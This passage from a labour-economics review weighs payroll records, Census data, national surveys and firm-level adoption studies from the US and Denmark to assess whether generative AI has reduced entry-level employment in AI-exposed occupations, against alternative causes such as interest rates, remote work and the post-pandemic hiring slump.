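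An invented example shows why this date can be later than the one on a simple chart. A software firm has 80 young workers in exposed jobs and 20 in others, and a care company has 10 and 90. In 2023 the software firm cuts both groups by 10%, while the care company expands both by 10%. Exposed employment across the two firms falls from 90 to 83 and other employment rises from 110 to 117, giving a kept-pace gap of 13%. But γ is zero, because neither firm changed its mix of staff.

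According to the February 2026 note by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, γ falls noticeably only from 2024, although the lines in the simple charts diverge from late 2022 or 2023. Employment follows hiring with a delay, so a fall visible in 2024 suggests that firms began hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs during 2023. Companies first had AI tools designed for them that year, so this timing fits the AI explanation best. But the fit depends on an estimate that weakened in August 2026, when data repairs shrank the figure for the most exposed quintile.

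The decline appears at a similar time in Swedish records. Lodefalk and colleagues also compared workers at the same employer and found that it accelerated sharply in 2024 and 2025. When they moved the assumed start date back to July 2022, between the first Swedish rate rise and ChatGPT's release, the estimates stayed flat through 2023. By early 2025 the decline had reached 4.9% among workers aged 26 to 30, close to the 5.5% for those aged 22 to 25. However, missing occupation records may account for part of the acceleration.

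Fortune (2026), citing the Stanford dashboard, reported that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs shrank by 2.8% in the period to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year afterwards. Under the ageing arithmetic, a single cut in hiring produces a steady or slowing decline. The faster decline could therefore mean that employers cut hiring a second time, or that the original cut was spread over 2022 and 2023 and so took longer to have its full effect.

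### The pandemic boom and its reversal

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile of jobs relative to the least exposed, using firms that had been in the ADP sample since 2018. The pre-trend is largely a boom followed by a bust. During the pandemic, hiring fell less in exposed jobs and departures fell more, probably because people could do the work from home.

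| Date | Most exposed relative to least exposed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | About −17 |

Since the 2020 peak, the exposed group has lost about 30 points. The first 13 reversed the boom, and the other 17 took the group below its pre-boom position. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the decline had only reversed the boom, it should have ended in late 2022, but it continued for more than three years. They take this as a reason to favor explanations based on lasting changes, such as AI, disrupted schooling or remote work, over temporary ones.

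The steady pace of the decline is a problem for the AI explanation. The exposed group lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release (about 5.4 a year) and 17 points in the 43 months after it (about 4.7 a year), with no sign of a break. If AI caused the later decline, its effect must have begun just as the pandemic reversal ended, and at almost the same pace. A single slow-moving cause, such as remote work, would not require that coincidence. But a reversal normally slows as it approaches the old level, so something must have kept the decline going.

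Overhiring during the boom, rather than new technology, could explain the decline. Firms that hired too many beginners in 2020 and 2021 may have hired fewer than usual in the following years, while those recruits moved into their late twenties. That could push employment in the youngest group below its old level for a while, but it should then recover, and it has not yet done so.

### The same gap after 2001 and 2008

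Young people usually suffer most when hiring slows. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite 2018 research by Haltiwanger, Hyatt and McEntarfer showing that workers, especially young ones, move to better jobs mainly in good times. Meng and Chen applied today's AI exposure scores to the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions to test whether they also hit young workers hardest in the jobs AI can now do.

They used the QWI to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44, and the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. They measured the change from the year before each recession to about three years after that year ended, in the 21 states with data for all the episodes. For the recent period, they measured the change from the year ending in September 2022 to the last quarter of 2025. They designed these comparisons after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory.

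| Change in log employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

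The triple differences correspond to relative shortfalls of about 15%, 18% and 16%. Meng and Chen did not test whether the three estimates are equal, but each has a standard error of about 0.04 or 0.05, which is larger than the differences between them.

Gaps of this size between young and older workers in exposed industries also appeared in 2001 and 2008, before language models existed, so such a gap is not by itself evidence of AI. Remote work was also rare then. The earlier episodes don't suggest that high interest rates were the cause either, since the Fed was cutting rates through 2001 and from September 2007. The common factor is a fall in hiring, which supports a general slump as the explanation more than borrowing costs specifically.

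The recent gap appeared without a recession. In the earlier recessions, employment of workers aged 35 to 44 in exposed industries fell by 7% to 8%. This time it rose by about 2%, although the estimate is imprecise and the true change could be zero. A decline that spares experienced workers fits the AI explanation well, but it also fits a labor market with little hiring or firing.

Employment of older workers in exposed industries grew about 5 log points less than that of older workers elsewhere, a lag that did not appear in either earlier episode. Something may therefore be holding back employment in exposed industries at every age, with a much larger effect on the youngest workers.

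The recent balance of hires and separations closely resembles that of 2001. Meng and Chen split each triple difference into hires still employed at the end of the quarter, separations from continuing jobs, and a remainder that includes ageing. Hires contributed −0.148 in the recent period and −0.143 around 2001, while separations contributed −0.089 and −0.087. In 2008–09, hires contributed only −0.030 and separations −0.115. The 2001 recession followed the collapse of the dot-com boom, which also left technology firms with more staff than they needed, so the resemblance is consistent with the idea that the recent decline followed overhiring during the pandemic.

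Survey data on individuals suggest that in recent years young workers have had trouble getting into exposed occupations. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that each month about 0.5 fewer people per 100 young workers entered these occupations from unemployment or from outside the labour force, though this result was only marginally significant. Exits from them did not rise.

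The 2020 recession was an exception, with young workers in exposed jobs gaining 13 points on other young workers in the ADP sample. A recession's effect on this group seems to depend on which industries it hits. The dot-com collapse and the financial crisis both hit exposed industries directly, whereas the pandemic hit restaurants, hotels and shops.

The choice of base year may also exaggerate the recent figure. In the ADP sample, young workers in exposed jobs were still above their pre-pandemic position for most of the year ending in September 2022. If the same was true in the QWI, part of the −0.178 reflects the end of the pandemic boom.

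### Ordinary periods and shuffled labels

To find out how large the gap gets without a recession, Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for 30 overlapping three-year windows between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the 2007–09 recession. The central 95% of results ran from −0.084 to +0.083, with a median of +0.055. The recent −0.178 is about twice as far below zero as the bottom of that range. It was also outside the range of −0.088 to +0.105 that they found after matching the timing of the windows more closely to the recent episode. But sixteen years contain only about five separate three-year periods, so these ranges rest on less evidence than 30 independent windows would provide.

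They also tested whether exposure distinguishes the industries that lost young workers. They randomly reassigned the "exposed" label among industries 999 times and recalculated the triple difference each time. If exposure didn't matter, the real result should look like a typical shuffled one, but only one shuffle gave a result as extreme, for a p-value of 0.002.

The researchers then shuffled labels only within broad sectors, so that finance, for example, kept its actual number of exposed industries. This time 120 of the 999 shuffles produced a gap as extreme, for a p-value of 0.121. A gap this large is therefore not unusual once the test accounts for which sectors contain the exposed industries. Much of the pattern could come from trouble in a few sectors, such as finance or information, regardless of what AI can do in their individual industries.

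The within-sector test makes a real effect of AI hard to detect in sectors where almost every industry is exposed, because reshuffling the labels there barely changes anything. AI therefore remains a possible cause, but the result removes the assurance that the first p-value seemed to give.

### What the dates do to each explanation

| Result | AI | Interest rates or a hiring slump | Remote work |
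|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies in exposed jobs lose ground before 2022, and the class of 2021 starts behind | Did not start the decline | Rates did not start it either | Fits |
| Unemployment claims rise from early 2022 and level off after ChatGPT | Counts against | Fits | Says little |
| The gap within firms becomes notable in 2024 | Fits best | Hard to explain by rates, which were about to fall | Fits only if its effects are slow |
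| The decline goes 17 points below the 2018–19 level | Fits | Needs a slump that lasts | Fits |
| Similar gaps follow 2001 and 2008–09 | The gap is not specific to AI | Supports a slump, not high rates | The gap can occur without it |
| Older workers in exposed industries keep their jobs this time | Fits | Fits a low-hire, low-fire market | Fits |

No single explanation covers every row. Most plausibly, the pandemic reversal, the hiring slump and perhaps remote work started the decline, and AI added to it from about 2023 or 2024. Tucker's Census Bureau data complicate this account because they show a sudden drop in hires in late 2022, after the fall in vacancies but before most companies could have adopted AI.

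Outside recessions, young workers in exposed industries usually gained ground relative to older ones (the median was +0.055). If a slump is the main cause of the gap, it should therefore start to close once the national hires rate recovers from 3.3%. AI and remote work become much more likely causes if the gap does not close after hiring recovers.

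## Whether the gap appears in national statistics

Most of the evidence for the gap comes from the clients of one payroll company, while researchers who use national data have often found little or no effect of AI on American jobs. The best-known sceptics, at the Budget Lab at Yale University, tracked the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found it broadly stable (Brookings, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*). They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

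Two 2025 studies, one by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group and one by Chandar, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, including Chandar, cite both studies and agree with them.

Unemployment among recent graduates has not jumped either. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI to make an effect detectable. They found no spike in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but are not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, though the 2026 increase in this broader rate was still not significant.

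These findings are consistent with the payroll gap, because a loss among people in their early twenties has little effect on a national total. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, Dallas Fed, 2026) uses the CPS to divide occupations into three groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and September 2025, the most exposed group's share of employment among workers aged 20 to 24 fell from 16.4% to 15.5%. That age group makes up about 9% of the labour force. By the paper's arithmetic, even if everyone behind that fall had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points (0.9 × 0.09).

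The Budget Lab's results are therefore good evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence about beginners. To check whether the payroll gap appears nationally, researchers need data that separate workers by age.

### The Census Bureau's employer records

*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, provides the most direct support for the payroll findings. It uses the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which come from administrative records linking employers to their employees. It compares industry-state cells, each a detailed industry in one state, such as insurance in Ohio.

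Regression-adjusted employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of cells over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries remained stable. Tucker attributes the fall in employment mainly to hiring, which dropped immediately and stayed low. Young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in the most exposed industries than in others.

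The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, mostly because the workforce had shrunk. An industry that has 100 young workers and hires 30 a quarter has a hiring rate of 30%. If it cuts hires to 24, the rate drops to 24%. Once its young workforce has shrunk to 80, the same 24 hires bring the rate back to 30%, although the industry is still hiring a fifth fewer people than before.

Meng and Chen reconstructed these statistics and found the same pattern. They compared the year ending in the first quarter of 2025 with the year before ChatGPT's release. Relative to other industries, the number of young hires still employed at the end of the quarter fell by about 18% in exposed industries, but the hiring rate fell by only 6%. The number of young people leaving continuing jobs fell by about 15% because fewer worked there, while the rate at which they left hardly changed.

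Tucker found that higher exposure went with lower employment among young workers and fewer hires in most parts of the economy, even though the most exposed industries are mainly in a handful of sectors. This partly answers the worry, raised by Meng and Chen's test of shuffled labels, that trouble in the finance or information sector could be producing the whole pattern.

The timing is harder to explain by AI. Tucker reads the sudden drop in hires as consistent with an immediate effect of ChatGPT, but few firms could have reorganised their work that quickly. The quarterly data also make the start of the drop hard to date. Meng and Chen's reconstruction uses the third quarter of 2022 as the base for hires, so the first "after" quarter is the fourth, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month.

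Tucker compared young workers with older workers in the same industries and found that some trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. Tucker considers remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible reasons. Other measures changed more abruptly when ChatGPT was released, including backfill hires, which replace people who have left, and job gains for young workers.

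Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation by estimating how employment, hiring and separations in each industry group respond, quarter by quarter, to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Industries with high AI exposure were not especially sensitive to these changes. Tucker estimated that policy surprises up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of the relative fall in young employment by mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 points.

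Unlike the Stanford economists' control, which relies on responses to policy before 2020, this calculation includes the 2022–23 rate rises. But it counts only the unexpected part of those rises, and the part businesses expected could also have reduced hiring.

### The payroll sample against a national survey

The American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual Census Bureau survey, records both age and occupation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to check the ADP sample over the same period, 2022 to 2024. For workers aged 22 to 25, they subtracted employment growth in the least exposed quintile of occupations from growth in the most exposed.

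The gap was −0.132 (about 13 percentage points) in the ADP sample and −0.022 in the ACS. The 95% confidence interval for the ACS figure, −0.055 to +0.011, includes zero but is far from the ADP figure, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. The type of worker cannot explain it either, because the gap was still only −0.019 when the economists limited the ACS to full-time civilian employees, as in the ADP sample.

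The two sources differ much more in some sectors than in others. The table gives each sector's share of employment among workers aged 22 to 25, and the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles.

| Sector | Share of young jobs, ACS | Share of young jobs, ADP | Gap, ACS | Gap, ACS without weights | Gap, ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 22% | 34% | −0.213 | −0.244 | −0.231 |
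| Goods-producing | 20% | 23% | +0.057 | +0.056 | −0.037 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 21% | 18% | −0.049 | −0.097 | −0.109 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24% | 16% | +0.245 | +0.112 | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 14% | 10% | −0.015 | −0.042 | −0.080 |
| All sectors | 100% | 100% | −0.019 | −0.042 | −0.132 |

ADP's data and the national statistics nearly agree in professional, information and financial services. This agreement is the best evidence that the ADP gap is real where AI exposure is highest, and that ADP's clients are not unusual among office employers.

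In education, health and public administration, the gap runs in opposite directions in the ACS and the ADP sample. In the ACS, employment of young workers fell by 12% in the least exposed jobs and rose by 13% in the most exposed. In the ADP sample, it rose by 15% in the least exposed jobs and by 7% in the most exposed.

If the ACS gap in this one sector were the same as the ADP gap, the ACS total would move from about −0.02 to −0.10, which would remove around two-thirds of the disagreement. ADP's heavier concentration in office sectors matters much less, because giving each sector its national share of young jobs would shrink the ADP gap only from about −0.13 to −0.11. Both results are approximate because the sector figures do not average exactly to the totals.

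Part of the disagreement comes from the survey's weights. A respondent's weight is the number of people they represent, and the Census Bureau sets the weights so that the totals match its population estimates. It revised those estimates substantially for 2024, mainly because it had a better method for measuring international migration. The revision most affected people who are not householders, such as adults living with their parents. Non-householders make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed.

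In an invented example, the survey reaches 100 young workers in low-exposure jobs in 2022, each representing 100 people, and 110 in 2024, each representing 88. The estimated number of these workers falls from 10,000 to 9,680, even though the survey reached more of them. A fall like this makes low-exposure jobs look weaker than they were and hides part of the gap. The Census Bureau advises users to avoid comparing totals across these years where possible.

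Counting respondents without weights roughly doubles the ACS gap, from −0.022 to −0.047 for all workers and from −0.019 to −0.042 for full-time employees, but the gap is still only about a third of ADP's. In education, health and public administration, dropping the weights turns the 12% fall in the least exposed jobs into a 5% rise. Unweighted counts can also shift because the kinds of people who answer a survey can change from year to year.

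The national gap for 2022 to 2024 was probably closer to 2 to 5 points than to 13. One possible reason is that young people moved to employers outside the ADP sample. If graduates who would once have joined banks or consulting firms took office jobs in hospitals and local government, employment in exposed jobs would fall at ADP's clients and rise in the public and health sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise the possibility of such a shift and warn against applying their magnitudes to the whole economy. The comparison stops in 2024, and by mid-2026 the ADP gap on this measure had grown to about 20 points.

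### How small a gap the monthly survey can detect

The CPS is more up to date than the ACS, but it reaches only about 60,000 households a month. Between 2021 and mid-2026, its monthly sample included 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, 30 to 63 young customer service workers and 17 to 41 young home health aides.

If a survey finds an average of 36 people in a group, chance alone typically moves the count by about √36 = 6, or 17%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that estimated employment for young workers in a single occupation often swung by 20% or more from one month to the next. Labour markets don't change that quickly, so a CPS chart of one such group is nearly useless.

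Meng and Chen reduce the noise by combining occupations and averaging over many months. They calculate a triple difference, comparing workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, the most exposed fifth of occupations with the rest, and November 2022 to June 2025 with the first ten months of 2022. The average change was −0.018, with a standard error of 0.040. On its own, this looks like evidence of no change.

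The smallest effect that a study can reliably detect depends on its standard error. Under the usual convention, a study should have an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. This requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 come from the significance test and 0.84 from the 80% chance:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × 0.040 = 0.112

Meng and Chen report 0.113, a shortfall of about 11%. The kept-pace gap in the ADP sample reached 15% by July 2025, but it started near zero, so its average over the period was probably about 7% or 8%. The CPS would have had only about an even chance of detecting a gap of that size. The measures are not identical, but the early CPS result cannot rule out the payroll finding.

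The CPS triple difference became more negative in mid-2025. It averaged −0.127 (standard error 0.056) from July 2025 to September 2026, a relative shortfall of about 12%. Meng and Chen had chosen both periods in a time-stamped plan, so they did not pick the later one for its result. Their QWI estimates also became more negative.

| Source | To mid-2025 | From July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, exposed occupations | −0.018 (0.040) | −0.127 (0.056), to September 2026 |
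| QWI, exposed industries | −0.076 (0.029) | −0.156 (0.043), to December 2025 |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. The QWI show a significant gap in the earlier period, while the CPS shows none. The CPS sample may have been too small to detect it.

The CPS decline is also different in kind from the payroll one. Meng and Chen break it into the change in log employment for each group:

(young exposed 0.002 − young other 0.079) − (older exposed 0.086 − older other 0.036) = −0.077 − 0.050 = −0.127

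In the CPS, the number of young people in exposed occupations hardly changed, whereas in the ADP sample it fell by about 11%. The CPS gap exists because employment rose among young people in other occupations and older people in exposed ones, with the older workers accounting for about two-fifths of the gap. On this evidence, young people nationally have missed out on growth in exposed jobs, but the number of those jobs they hold may not have fallen.

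The size of the gap also depends on how researchers weight the data. When Meng and Chen gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the later CPS estimate shrank to −0.020 and was no longer significant (p = 0.33). If one occupation with 100 young workers loses 20, and nine occupations with five each lose none, total employment falls by 14%, from 145 to 125, but the average change across the ten occupations is only −2%. A small equal-weight estimate can therefore mean that the decline happened in a few large occupations.

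The absence of a gap in the CPS can also reflect the survey's limits. The method uses only cells in which the CPS found somebody, so it misses the loss when a cell goes from one respondent to none. The QWI, which are much less sparse, still show a gap with equal weights (−0.162 nationally). They are therefore the stronger evidence, although an industry-level decline is not necessarily a decline in exposed occupations.

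The CPS result remains fragile under other checks. With two alternative exposure scores, the later estimates are −0.076 and −0.073. Excluding the fifth of occupations most sensitive to the business cycle gives −0.092. None of the three is significant. All these estimates are negative, but the survey is too small to distinguish a 3% gap from a 20% gap.

### Which young workers are missing

The November 2026 revision of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, by Dominski, Boes and Lee, also uses the CPS but measures exposure differently. The economists scored how much of each occupation's work AI could do at four stages: before generative AI, with chatbots, with reasoning models and with AI agents. They split the tasks in O\*NET into about 99,000 subtasks and had models from three companies rate each. They then compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half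 of 2026.

For each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure, its number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to other occupations. A standard deviation is 12 points on a 100-point scale, roughly the difference between the average office occupation and the average computer occupation. The decline was smaller, at 3% to 5%, over three-year periods ending in 2025, which also suggests that the gap widened recently. The economists found no such pattern between 2017 and 2022.

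Total employment in the exposed occupations did not change significantly. Under-30s hold about a quarter of these jobs, so an 8% fall among them would reduce the total by only 2%, which the CPS could easily miss.

The decline was largest among young people without degrees. Most of it came from office support and especially customer service, not from the technical occupations where AI improved most. Chandar's earlier CPS study, which ran to early 2025, found a similar pattern in the most exposed quarter of occupations. There, occupations with many graduates, such as software development, grew, while those with few, such as customer service, shrank.

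This is a problem for the simplest version of the AI explanation, in which young workers lose most where AI is most capable. Employers might find it easier to use AI for customer queries than for software engineering, so capability may matter less than how readily a firm can use it. But offshoring and ordinary software could also be causes here, as they could for bookkeeping. Some of the estimated decline may not come from office work at all. Dominski and colleagues measure it relative to jobs such as health care and personal services, where the number of young workers held up and exposure rose little. Strong demand for care workers would widen the gap even if office employers had changed nothing.

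Remote work accounts for some of the result, but probably not all of it. Adjusting for the change in each occupation's share of teleworkers since 2023 barely affected the estimated decline. Also adjusting for the level of telework cut the estimate by up to half and made it less precise.

Meanwhile, graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the exposed occupations. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share of full-time workers under 30 fell by about 1.6 percentage points, and the share with a degree rose by about 1.8 points. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had previously worked in these occupations, which suggests that fewer young people were entering them.

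Atkinson and Yamco found more direct evidence of this. They measured the share of people entering the labour force, such as students finishing their courses, who found a job in each group of occupations within the first month. For young entrants, that share held steady only in the least exposed occupations. In the most exposed, it has fallen by more than three percentage points since a peak in November 2023.

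The Dallas Fed researchers say that past business cycles do not show this pattern. This seems to conflict with Meng and Chen, who found similar gaps after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, but those gaps were in total employment, while the Dallas Fed measured entry from outside the labour force. Meng and Chen also followed individuals in the CPS from month to month and could not isolate a drop in entry. The Dallas Fed's result remains suggestive, and the researchers warn that education or another factor linked to exposure could explain it.

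If jobs are lost through reduced entry-level hiring, unemployment figures are the wrong place to look for the loss. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effects across the whole economy may appear as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment. The Dallas Fed was making a firmer case by September 2026, with Smith (2026) writing in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that evidence suggests generative AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently than people.

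A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), groups graduates by degree instead of occupation, so it includes those who never entered an exposed occupation. Among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. That shift may also explain why the ADP records show so little change in pay, since a graduate who takes a job in a shop instead of an accounting firm earns less even though the pay for each job stays the same.

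## Whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners

Neither payroll records nor national surveys show which employers use AI. Two accountancy firms count as equally exposed to AI if their staff have the same job titles, even if one uses a chatbot to do its bookkeeping and the other has banned chatbots. If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the first firm should be cutting its hiring of beginners more than the second. Researchers in the United States and Europe have looked for this difference and found conflicting results.

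### What a comparison of firms can show

Higher interest rates, remote work and disrupted schooling should affect similar firms in much the same way whether or not they use AI, so comparing adopters with non-adopters removes much of the effect of these factors. Suppose two consultancies each employed 100 juniors in 2022. The one that adopted AI now employs 80, and the other employs 92. A study of exposed occupations would find an average fall of 14%. If we compare the two firms, we can attribute 8 of the adopter's 20 lost jobs to whatever affected both firms, which leaves 12 that adoption might explain.

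Adoption is only a possible explanation for those 12, because firms do not adopt AI at random. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares listed US companies that had ChatGPT Enterprise with those that did not. The median adopter had 2,934 employees in 2024, and the median non-adopter had 424. Companies that differ this much in size might have hired differently even without AI.

It is also hard to tell which firms have adopted AI. In a Census Bureau survey cited in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), 17% to 20% of US businesses reported using AI between December 2025 and May 2026. In the survey of senior executives in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the figure was 78%. The two surveys differ in their questions, their respondents and the weight they give large firms, so a firm classed as an adopter in one study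 can easily be in the comparison group in another.

Employers can also cut hiring before they adopt AI. Executives surveyed by Barrero and colleagues said AI had changed employment little so far, but they expected it to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years. A firm that stops recruiting graduates because it expects AI to reduce its need for them would still count as a non-adopter. Its cuts would narrow the hiring gap between adopters and non-adopters, so the comparison would understate AI's effect.

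Competition between firms also distorts the comparison between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose an adopter keeps its 100 juniors because it wins clients from a rival, and the rival cuts its juniors from 100 to 90. Adoption then appears to add 10 jobs, although the two firms together have lost 10. The comparison measures the difference between the two groups but not any effect AI has on both, which economists call the "missing intercept" problem.

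### US firms that recruit AI specialists

The strongest evidence that firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners comes from *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025, revised May 2026), by the Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger. They used LinkedIn profiles and job postings from Revelio Labs, covering 281,111 US firms up to March 2025.

A firm counted as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. A keyword search of 198.8 million postings found 603,152 that mentioned terms such as ChatGPT or prompt engineering. A language model then classified 131,845 of those as postings for "GenAI integrator" jobs. They came from 10,433 employers, which made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the jobs in the sample.

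To check the measure, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how workers describe their jobs on LinkedIn. The share of descriptions that mention generative AI rose by 1.35 percentage points more at adopters than at other firms. The measure still misses companies whose staff use chatbots without a specialist to organise it. These companies end up in the comparison group, which should make a real effect look smaller.

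Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and six quarters later it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and kept growing faster. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm, using firm-time effects, also gave a relative fall in junior employment of about 9%. Among juniors, the fall was largest in the jobs most exposed to AI.

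Hosseini and Lichtinger define "junior" by Revelio's two lowest seniority levels, as Lambert and Schindler did, not by age. By this definition, 55% of employees at the average non-adopting firm are junior.

Slower hiring accounts for the decline in junior employment at adopters. After 2022, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter relative to non-adopters, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the change in hiring as a drop of about 80%, but they divide it by the average for all firms, 5.06 junior hires per quarter. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their own junior hiring.

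#### How AI could help juniors and still reduce demand for them

In experiments, AI usually raises the output of inexperienced workers most, which seems to contradict a fall in junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger reconcile the two with a model in which AI changes the demand for juniors by taking over some of their tasks, speeding up the rest, and letting them do some work that used to need a senior colleague.

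Suppose a firm's juniors do 100 hours of work a week, and AI replaces 30 of those hours. Juniors become 10% faster at the other 70, which now take about 64 hours. They also take on 5 hours of work from seniors. If the firm's output stays the same, it needs about 69 hours of junior time instead of 100, even though each junior is more productive. An experiment that gives everyone a fixed task would measure only the 10% speedup.

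To test the model, the economists matched 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to O\*NET tasks. After ChatGPT's release, the tasks most exposed to AI became less common in adopters' junior postings, relative to non-adopters' postings. The difference was about 4 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure and was only marginally significant. Senior postings did not change in this way, and the economists found no sign of senior tasks moving into junior jobs.

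Other US postings also suggest that employers are rewriting jobs. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) examines why the average posting has contained less AI-exposed work since the third quarter of 2023. Employers' shift towards less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the decline, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. Junior jobs changed in both ways. The study did not compare adopters with other firms, so its results do not show whether AI use caused these changes.

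#### Did adoption come first?

The 9% fall appeared too early for adoption to explain all of it. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter for the whole study period, even if it first advertised for an AI specialist in 2025. But by mid-2024, when the fall reached 9%, more than 3,500 of the 10,433 adopters had not yet posted such a job.

A second analysis aligns firms by the date of their first AI posting. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was 8% lower after eight quarters. At that pace, a firm that adopted in early 2023 would have lost less than 8% of its junior employment by mid-2024, and one that adopted in 2025 would have lost none. The average decline across all eventual adopters should therefore have been well below 9%.

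One explanation is that firms used AI before they advertised for specialists. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest another, that ChatGPT changed what employers expected and led them to cut hiring before they adopted AI. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023. But if firms cut hiring early, junior employment should have fallen before adoption in the second analysis, and it did not. The two estimates do not fit together well, and something else that affected the same firms in early 2023 may explain part of the first.

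The economists tested whether interest rates could be a confounder. Between 2015 and 2021, adopters did not cut employment more than other firms after unexpected rate rises. Like the Stanford control for interest rates, this test relies on responses to policy before the steep rises of 2022 and 2023. To account for the technology boom and bust, the economists controlled for changes in junior and senior employment in each broad industry. Remote work remains a possible confounder, since firms that went remote were more likely to invest in AI afterwards, and Lambert and Schindler found that firms that went remote also hired a smaller share of juniors.

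### No difference between Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers about their employers' use of AI. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, customer support staff and teachers. About 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded to the latest round, in late 2024. The economists linked the answers to monthly government records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, which let them follow the same people and workplaces over time.

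About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard compared these workplaces with the others before and after ChatGPT's release. Selection is less of a problem here than in the US study because similar firms made different choices. Observable features of firms explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations.

Young people's employment has fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, as it has in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged AI. The estimates rule out an effect on the early-career share of employment larger than a third of a percentage point. The economists use this limit to work out how much of the national decline adoption could explain:

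43% of workplaces × 0.33 points = 0.14 points

The early-career share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from about 8%. Adoption could account for at most about a quarter of that decline. Hires and separations changed no differently at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, even where employers also provided training and their own chatbot.

Chatbots have had an average effect close to zero on earnings and hours, and the estimates rule out anything larger than 2%. Workers who used chatbots earned 4% to 9% more than similar colleagues who did not, but this gap predates chatbots. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with an AI policy, training or tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers have so far absorbed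 AI by reorganising work, not by changing how many people they employ.

Much of this evidence is stronger than the American evidence, but the groups it compares do not differ very much in AI use. Even at workplaces with no AI initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work and 7% used one every day. Encouragement alone raised daily use to 18%, and encouragement combined with training and a company chatbot raised it to 28%. The comparison therefore measures the effect of using AI somewhat more, rather than the effect of using it at all.

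Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss a hiring freeze that both began at the same time. Humlum and Vestergaard mention freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible reason for the national decline, along with the wider economy. They argue that adopters could affect their rivals only by changing their own hiring or pay, and that adopters have changed neither. This argument covers competition between firms, but not employers who react to news about AI.

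Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since 2022, especially IT support and clerical work. This appears to favour newcomers, but they surveyed only people who already had jobs in the 11 occupations, so the result cannot show whether others failed to get in.

### American firms that spend the most on AI

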